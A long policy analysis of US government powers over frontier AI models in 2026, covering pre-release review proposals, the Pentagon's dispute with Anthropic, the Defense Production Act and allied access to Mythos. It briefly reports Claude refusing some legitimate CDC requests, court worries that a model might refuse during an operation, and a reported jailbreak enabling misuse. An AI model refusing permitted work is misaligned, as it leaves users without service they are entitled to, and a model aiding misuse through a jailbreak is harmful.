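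The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. It objects to a president doing so alone, in secret and without a law. A licensing law applied openly could be better for customers than the present arrangement, because it would normally come with a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Under a secret voluntary process, a developer may be unable to tell a foreign ministry when to expect a model, or why it can't have one.

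### Changes in the autumn

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The signers included leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, as well as Elon Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them and have a committee of each company's board read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

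Auditors who report to a company's board may catch careless practices, but they cannot delay a release, and customers may never learn of the auditors' findings.

Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in early October Trump chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice. VandeHei also considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models thoroughly. Putting the NSA in charge of reviewing models probably improves the technical judgements but makes the reasons for them harder to obtain.

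### A graded response

In June the government went from private talks to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposes that Congress create an independent review agency with a range of measures between those extremes. He matches each measure to the seriousness of the finding but does not specify who would keep access, so the last column of the table gives the most natural reading of his proposal.

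| What the agency finds | What happens | Who would probably keep access |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | The developer patches the model and monitors its use | Everyone |
| A moderate boost to misuse | Release with conditions, narrower access and more detailed logs | Most customers, with risky features reserved for users whose identity the developer has checked |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a compulsory fix | Approved users, such as security defenders |
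| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and the involvement of other agencies | Perhaps only the developer and the government |

The agency would decide at every step. It would normally review a model for 30 days before release. Outside experts would check the results, and the review would end with written findings. If someone reported an urgent danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. Independent experts would test the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written decision within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the restriction would lapse. The government would carry the burden of proof, and the developer could challenge the decision in court.

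These time limits apply mainly to the decision, and Rasser sets no maximum for how long an order may last once the agency has justified it. A court appeal can take months, and a foreign customer would probably have to rely on the developer to bring it. A deadline that ends a restriction automatically may therefore protect customers better than the right to appeal.

This kind of system can only limit access. To make a company keep serving particular users, the government would need other powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act.

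### How it would have worked in June

Rasser reports that in the June case, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found, and that the letter to Anthropic followed about 24 hours later. He objects that the government's decision rested on one company's private, untested report about a competitor.

Under his plan, Amazon would have taken its report to the agency, which would already have had test results for Fable 5 from the pre-launch review. The most important test would have been whether the jailbreak let an attacker do anything that weaker models could not. Anthropic later ran that test. An agency with the right models and staff could probably have finished it within 72 hours, or by the evening of 15 June if it had started when the letter arrived.

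If the agency had confirmed Anthropic's account, it would have stopped at the first step. Customers would have kept Fable 5 while Anthropic trained a filter against the technique, as it later did. If the agency had instead confirmed Sacks's account, that the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyberweapon, it would have been justified in taking the third step, and approved security teams could have kept using Fable 5 while the public waited. Temporary restrictions would have changed little for Mythos 5, which was already limited to trusted partners. If officials were worried about one foreign partner, they could have removed that partner.

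The restriction might not have been shorter under Rasser's agency. Commerce lifted the actual controls after 18 days, and the agency could have kept a temporary order in place for a month before explaining it. But customers would have had a narrower restriction and a date by which the government had to justify it.

The plan also carries a risk that the government avoided in June. Because the temporary order comes after the 72-hour review, a dangerous model might stay online for three days after the first report. Congress could let the agency suspend a model while it checks the claim, but a false alarm would then cut off customers again. A sensible compromise would be to filter out only the reported technique during those three days, even if this also blocked some harmless requests.

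The shortage of money and staff is a larger obstacle. Rasser wants to build the agency around CAISI, the government's testing centre, which has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year, a tiny fraction of the developers' own budgets. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements to test models from five companies before release. The new agency could borrow specialists from the NSA, but it would then depend partly on an organisation that rarely explains its decisions.

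A compulsory 30-day review would slow American companies if it began only after their own tests ended. A month's delay would use up about a third of their lead over the best open-weight model. Rasser expects most of the review to happen alongside the tests developers already run. He also thinks a trusted certificate could help sales, as the FedRAMP programme did when it gave federal agencies a shared security standard for cloud services.

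Others worry that the companies or the president would capture the agency. Rasser's safeguards include fixed terms for its leaders, public findings, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress rather than industry fees. These would not guarantee independence, but an agency that has to publish its reasons would be harder to influence than a cabinet secretary who can be lobbied privately by phone.

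### The December cryptography case

At the end of 2026, the government faced a danger that came from research inside the companies rather than from a model on sale. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product. Anyone who finds a quick way to solve such a problem can read messages or forge signatures that depend on it. "Post-quantum" encryption relies on different problems, chosen because quantum computers should not be able to solve them either.

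VandeHei reports that, in private talks since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results. The account of the request rests on unnamed sources. On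 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

The public warnings were also hard to interpret. On 2 December the NSA called the companies' discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, a joint notice by three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if an attack is possible in principle but still needs a great deal of work or compute.

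Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the federal post-quantum standards.

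| Subject | What the companies said they would do or had done | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| The findings | Restricted access; no publication of methods or exact dates | Which algorithms are weak, and which outsiders know |
| Further research | Nothing specific | Whether they had paused it or moved it to a small team |
| Their models | Tighter security around the strongest ones, and more safeguards against helping with new attacks | How much legitimate cryptographic work the safeguards will block |
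| Their own systems | A move to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems | Which systems count as critical |

The statement does not mention a request for a pause, and parts of it read like an argument against one. The companies say that looking for weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

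That is a good reason to keep looking, but how many people should take part is a separate question. Each additional researcher or copy gives spies another chance to steal the results. A small team could keep most of the defensive benefit while lowering that risk. It would also make the NSA, which also breaks foreign codes, one of the few outsiders to know which systems are weak.

Under both the executive order and Rasser's plan, the government examines a model that is close to release or already on sale. Neither was designed for this case, in which the models were unreleased and the danger came from a mathematical result that would remain dangerous even if the developer deleted the model that found it. It is also unclear from outside whether the classified tests of hacking ability include breaking codes.

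In this case, foreign governments lost information rather than service. They use much of the same encryption but cannot learn from the companies' statement which parts to replace first. They can still protect themselves by moving to the post-quantum standards, which anyone may use without American permission. The new safeguards may also stop foreign cryptographers from using commercial models to test their own countries' systems.

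### Bills in Congress

A compulsory review, or a clear power to suspend a model, would need a new law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, subject to conditions including public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. It describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced by August 2026, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

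The title of the AI Kill Switch Act suggests a power to shut models down, which would give the highest step of Rasser's plan a firmer legal basis. Without the lower steps, officials would still have to choose between a shutdown and doing nothing. The Frontier Act, or any other bill on frontier models, would help customers more if it required officials to consider narrower measures first and made every restriction expire unless officials gave reasons for renewing it. Foreign customers would also need exemptions for allied governments, since American courts and legislators have little reason to put them first.

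Two other bills deal mainly with information. According to Tech Policy Press, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Such a rule might have alerted Congress to the Amazon report in June, but it would not have kept Fable 5 available.

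Some developers want the government to have more power. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside the companies. He also suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Another of his ideas is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This would slow research at the leading companies but not necessarily delay customers, who could use the new model in the meantime.

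Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits and assessments, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. This objection is strong against rules that apply to every model, but weaker against an emergency power over the few models that cross a high threshold, because almost no small company has such a model. But small models can also be dangerous, as VandeHei and Allen note, especially when users can download them and remove their safeguards. A law that exempts small models would leave part of the risk in place.

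In mid-September PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws by 2 December, so the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act remained proposals. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

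## How a government secures service from its own AI companies

Export controls and pre-release reviews can block access to a model, but they can't make a company serve anyone. Even a government with the leading developers in its own country may be refused by one of them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic would not allow the US military to use Claude for two purposes.

A government can secure service from its own AI companies by negotiating better contract terms, buying from several suppliers, running copies of a model on its own networks or buying part of a company. If these fail, it can exclude the company from government work or legally compel it to provide service. The Pentagon tried or threatened several of these measures within a few months.

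### Contract terms

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the order, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The military accepted a usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers, which permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The policy still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

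In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract to buy AI services.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model could combine records that an agency may legally buy into a detailed profile of every citizen. An "any lawful use" clause would allow this until Congress or a court forbade it.

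OpenAI announced a contract for classified work within a day of Anthropic's exclusion. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, report that OpenAI claimed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. But they note a debate over whether the published wording adds much to "all lawful use", because it ties the limits to laws and Pentagon policies that the government can change. If it adds little, the two companies' limits covered similar uses and differed mainly in who could change them.

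The contract itself gave the Pentagon little commercial leverage over Anthropic. A year's payments of $100 million would have covered about one day of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. The company had far more to lose if defence contractors and other customers dropped Claude to stay on good terms with the government, as some might. It told the court that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

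### Several suppliers

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. In July 2025 the department had signed agreements of the same maximum value with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A contract with a second AI company helps in an emergency only if that company's model already runs on the systems where the military needs it. Anthropic, which says it was the first frontier developer on classified networks, needed 18 months of vetting to get the security clearance that let it support classified projects, and a separate certification for sensitive unclassified work. A supplier without those approvals may need months before it can take over, even if its model is just as good.

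The military therefore has to pay for some duplication. It could give a fifth of its routine work to a second model, so that staff know how to use it and engineers have already connected it to the right databases. This costs more than using a single supplier and means that a weaker model does some of the work, but the military could then change suppliers by expanding its use of a model it already has.

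Buying from several companies offers less protection if they all object to the same thing. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, but some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Because researchers are scarce, a refusal that begins with one company's staff could spread to its rivals.

### Copies on government networks

The military can protect itself from a sudden cut-off by running its own copy of a model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot alter that copy, shut it down or read what users ask it. By August, the government had largely stopped relying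 on the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly change a future model before delivering it. This is harder to rule out, because nobody can test every response a model could give. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operations, and the government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other company's opaque model.

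The copy also gave the military more practical freedom than the contract did, because Anthropic could neither see whether the Pentagon broke the usage policy nor block it from doing so. A model can still refuse a request because of its training or filters. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

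A stored copy also falls behind the newest models within months. Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software; it has to train a replacement. A military with its own copy can therefore fight a war lasting weeks without the developer's help, but it needs the developer for the next model.

### Equity stakes

A government can also buy shares in a supplier, but the rights that come with them matter more than the size of the stake. When the US government took about a tenth of Intel in 2025, it agreed to be a passive owner without a board seat. A similar stake in an AI developer would bring in money if the company did well, but it would not entitle the military to a particular model.

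Two other deals from 2025 gave the government more say. The Pentagon bought a stake in the rare-earths company MP Materials, guaranteed it a minimum price, and committed to buying magnets from a new plant. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, Washington received a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. An equivalent share in an AI developer could let the government block a sale of the company or stop it from moving its servers out of the country. A long-term supply contract could reserve compute for government work without the government buying shares.

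An ordinary 10% stake in a frontier developer worth $500 billion would cost $50 billion, or 250 times the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. Ownership would also give the government a financial reason to favour that developer in contracts and safety reviews, which could discourage competitors the government needs as alternatives. Foreign customers would have even more reason to doubt that the company could keep a promise Washington disliked.

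### From ultimatum to exclusion

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the company's restrictions.

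Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, two Pentagon contractors that provide Anthropic's computing power.

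The Pentagon's formal letters, dated 3 March, relied on two laws that let it keep a risky supplier out of its technology.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What the Pentagon may do | Keep the supplier out of its national-security systems, including as a subcontractor | Keep the supplier out of its purchases of covered technology, including as a subcontractor |
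| Notice to the company | None required | Normally 30 days, but none in urgent cases |
| Court that hears a challenge | A federal district court, here in California | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Latest ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon |

Congress wrote both laws with foreign threats in mind. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported use of either law before 2026, an order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported ties to Russia. That order applied only to contracts with intelligence agencies. Neither law lets the defence secretary alone impose a government-wide ban, or forbid contractors from using a company's product in their private business.

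### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the designation under § 3252 on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier by ordinary means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply during a war. Anthropic was therefore shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies.

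The same split remained after both courts decided the full cases. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a risk in § 3252 and that the record did not show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. She rejected only some claims, including one that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

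Much of Lin's reasoning rested on the Pentagon's behaviour after the announcement. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have been finishing a deal with the company.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the designation reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic can't switch off a deployed copy, so this fear makes most sense if it is about the model itself refusing.

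The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Section 4713 refers to people who may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, for any reason. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

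Henderson's reading fits the words around "manipulate" better, because sabotage and malicious functions involve hidden attacks, while Anthropic stated its limits openly in a contract. Still, the majority has a practical point, because a refusal can stop an operation even if no one intended harm.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Writing on 20 November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The government's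 separate appeal against the California injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Should a supplier be able to say no?

A commander needs to know before a mission starts that the equipment will work and that nobody outside the chain of command can withdraw it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Elected governments, unlike AI companies, answer to voters for military decisions. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

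The Pentagon's strongest evidence concerned a meeting in December 2025. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer to relax a ban, and in principle it was more generous than a refusal. But a commander in combat would have to plan without the exception, because the call might go unanswered.

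These arguments justify buying from someone else, but they don't require the Pentagon to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated commercial work, or to treat an openly stated contractual limit as sabotage. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. The government's lawyers later abandoned much of Hegseth's broader ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, records their statement that contractors could use Claude for non-military work. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

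Harsh treatment can also discourage the suppliers a government will need later. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. So far, this is evidence of fear but not of developers leaving defence work. OpenAI signed its contract almost immediately, and Anthropic kept negotiating. A developer that has not yet invested in clearances and military versions of its models might still decide the business isn't worth the risk.

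### What the exclusion cost the government

Within days of Trump's post, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the personnel office cut off Claude or began removing it. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause funded work that used Claude. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services asked employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it had no complete list of either when the ban began.

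The government soon wanted Anthropic's newer technology. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, and Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose designation of Anthropic under § 4713 was still in force. The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that parts of the government found the model too valuable to give up. But the ban had made it harder for other agencies and contractors to make plans that relied on Claude.

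The six-month transition is a rough measure of how hard it is to switch AI suppliers. A Pentagon memo of 5 March gave its offices 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. A model built into military software is hard to replace because engineers have to find every place that uses it, including inside contractors' products, then connect a new model, check that it gives dependable answers and retrain staff. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Endrias and Rozenshtein cite, American forces used Claude in the strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

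Endrias and Rozenshtein see a contradiction in calling a supplier an acute danger while relying on it for another six months. A gradual removal could make sense if the risk builds over time, since removing a model overnight might cause the failures the military fears. It is much harder to justify if the fear is that Anthropic might sabotage operations already under way. A replacement chosen at the start of the six months could also be well behind the frontier by the end.

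### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence, a term that now covers energy, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

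The Act's first main power is the priority-rated order. Suppose a factory has promised 100 parts to an airline and then receives a rated order for 60 from the Pentagon. If it can't meet both deadlines, it must deliver the Pentagon's parts first. Orders with the highest rating, DX, go ahead of those with the ordinary rating, DO. A company can't refuse a valid order because it prefers another customer. It is paid for the work, and the Act protects it from damages claims if obeying the order makes its other deliveries late.

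Allocation goes further by letting the government decide how a whole category of materials, services or facilities may be used. The government could, for example, reserve a share of every cloud company's AI chips for hospitals and defence. Before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption.

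Title III, a separate part of the Act, lets the government pay for new capacity through grants, loans and promises to buy. In October 2026 the Trump administration planned to spend up to $150 million on refineries this way, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). If an AI chip and the equipment around it cost $40,000, the same sum would buy 3,750 chips with their equipment. That would be useful for a small secure reserve but tiny next to the leading developers' data centres.

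The Act also lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision, with some protection from competition law. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reported that in June Trump cleared the way for such agreements on weapons production. AI developers and cloud companies could use one to settle in advance who would lend compute if a major data centre failed.

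Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, and the last long extension ran until 30 September 2025. The investment powers expire on the same date as the powers over priorities and allocation, so the refinery funding suggests that the administration considered both in force in October 2026. The munitions decision doesn't show that these powers remain in force, because the permission for voluntary agreements is permanent. A government lawyer would still need to confirm the expiry date before the government issued a rated order.

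### What the Act could compel

Compute is the simplest case. Cloud companies already sell time on AI chips, so a rated order could put the military's request ahead of a film studio's or a foreign ministry's. Allocation could also free chips now used to select advertisements or do other less urgent work. The order would apply to American companies, but their foreign customers might lose service and be unable to claim damages in an American court.

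An order for an existing model under the Defense Production Act raises a dispute about terms. The Act covers services as well as products, and Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov, a version for national-security users. In January 2001 the federal government used the Act to make natural-gas companies keep supplying a California utility close to bankruptcy, a precedent for compelling sellers to keep serving a buyer they would rather drop. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment".

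Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, since all its customers accept a usage policy and the military's was looser than most. The government could reply that the phrase covers commercial conditions such as price and delivery, and doesn't let a supplier choose which lawful missions to support. Anthropic's reading seems at least as natural. Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court had to choose between the two readings.

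If the Pentagon already has a copy of the model, an order that only removes contractual limits requires no engineering, because it would change what the military may do with the model, not how the model behaves.

The government's case is weakest when it demands a changed model. If Claude's training makes it refuse certain requests, Anthropic would have to train a new version to remove the refusals, and the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The government might call the new version a small adjustment to an existing product, but Anthropic could reply that the model ordered doesn't exist. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will say, a question the law hasn't settled.

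Even if the government won in court, it might not get a good model. The Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so researchers could resign instead of doing the work. Those who stayed might produce a version that failed in ways the military couldn't easily detect, and officials would struggle to tell reluctance from an honest technical failure. The government would then depend even more on a developer whose trustworthiness it already doubted.

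The penalties are also modest for a company of this size. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A court order to comply would probably matter more, because ignoring it could bring much larger penalties.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president respond to an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. After declaring an emergency, the president can block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. This power could stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a model's weights but would do little to make the developer serve the military.

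The law includes the power to "direct and compel", so an aggressive administration might look for a foreign interest in the developer. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that Anthropic's investors include state funds from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Passive shareholdings by friendly countries would be a weak basis for ordering an American company to work for its own government. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also held that the law's power to regulate imports does not include the power to impose tariffs, and three justices rejected a special exception for emergency laws.

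A president can't rely on a general claim of emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could pass a law allowing the government to take a model's weights, but the Constitution would probably require it to pay their owner fair value.

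## How allied governments bargain for access

Foreign governments can't use the Defense Production Act. France and Japan can't order Anthropic to keep serving their hospitals, so they have to persuade the company and, since June 2026, the US government. Most of the bargaining in 2026 concerned Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds software flaws. In October the bargaining was still going on, and no guarantee had been published.

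### Europe asks for Mythos

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in early April. European officials wanted access too, so they could learn what the model could do to European banks and power grids and repair flaws before attackers found them. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, who heads the EU's AI Office, told a parliamentary committee that her office had held talks with Anthropic. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the talks had not produced access. Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

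OpenAI offered the European Commission a competing model in May, in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads the company's talks with governments on this subject. The Commission could also threaten legal action. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed".

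Either kind of pressure may have led Anthropic to widen access, or it may have planned to do so anyway. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), the company told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners and reported that the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

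The new partners came from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* list that includes Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and seven of the EU's 27 members. NATO and Samsung also reportedly joined (9to5Mac, 2026).

ENISA's invitation still depended on terms for handling the model securely, which Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, describes as unsettled. The US order of 12 June came before the two sides had agreed on them. On 1 July, a day after Washington lifted the controls, the Commission said that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

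Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commission did have GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. Talking to two companies had therefore been useful. The delay may also have harmed Europe less than the political argument suggested. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already fixing flaws with less sophisticated models.

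### The summits in Evian and Ankara

The June order was awkward for the Europeans who most wanted to work with Washington. It came as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). Regnier challenged reporters to find "a more trusted partner than Europe". Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" at the different treatment.

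At the G7 summit's opening dinner in Evian, delegates and US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, discussed a possible exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). If Italy is a trusted partner, for example, every Italian hospital could qualify, whereas Washington can decide on each hospital separately if the partners are companies.

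President Macron appealed to American commercial interests. He said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed (Newsday, 2026). That made his warning more believable, since customers can stop using American AI only if they have an alternative.

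In the speech published on his office's website, PMINDIA, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi asked that democratic nations have access to frontier models to protect critical infrastructure, arguing that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are. He didn't mention the American order. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, made a similar case for Europe, pointing out that European and American financial systems are interconnected (The National, 2026). An attack on a bank in Frankfurt may also harm the bank's partners in New York.

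Neither argument produced a written promise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, and Canada supported it, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports no binding outcome. The EU and several European governments then joined Pax Silica in late June, while the controls were still in force, which gave Washington something it wanted before they had settled their access to the models.

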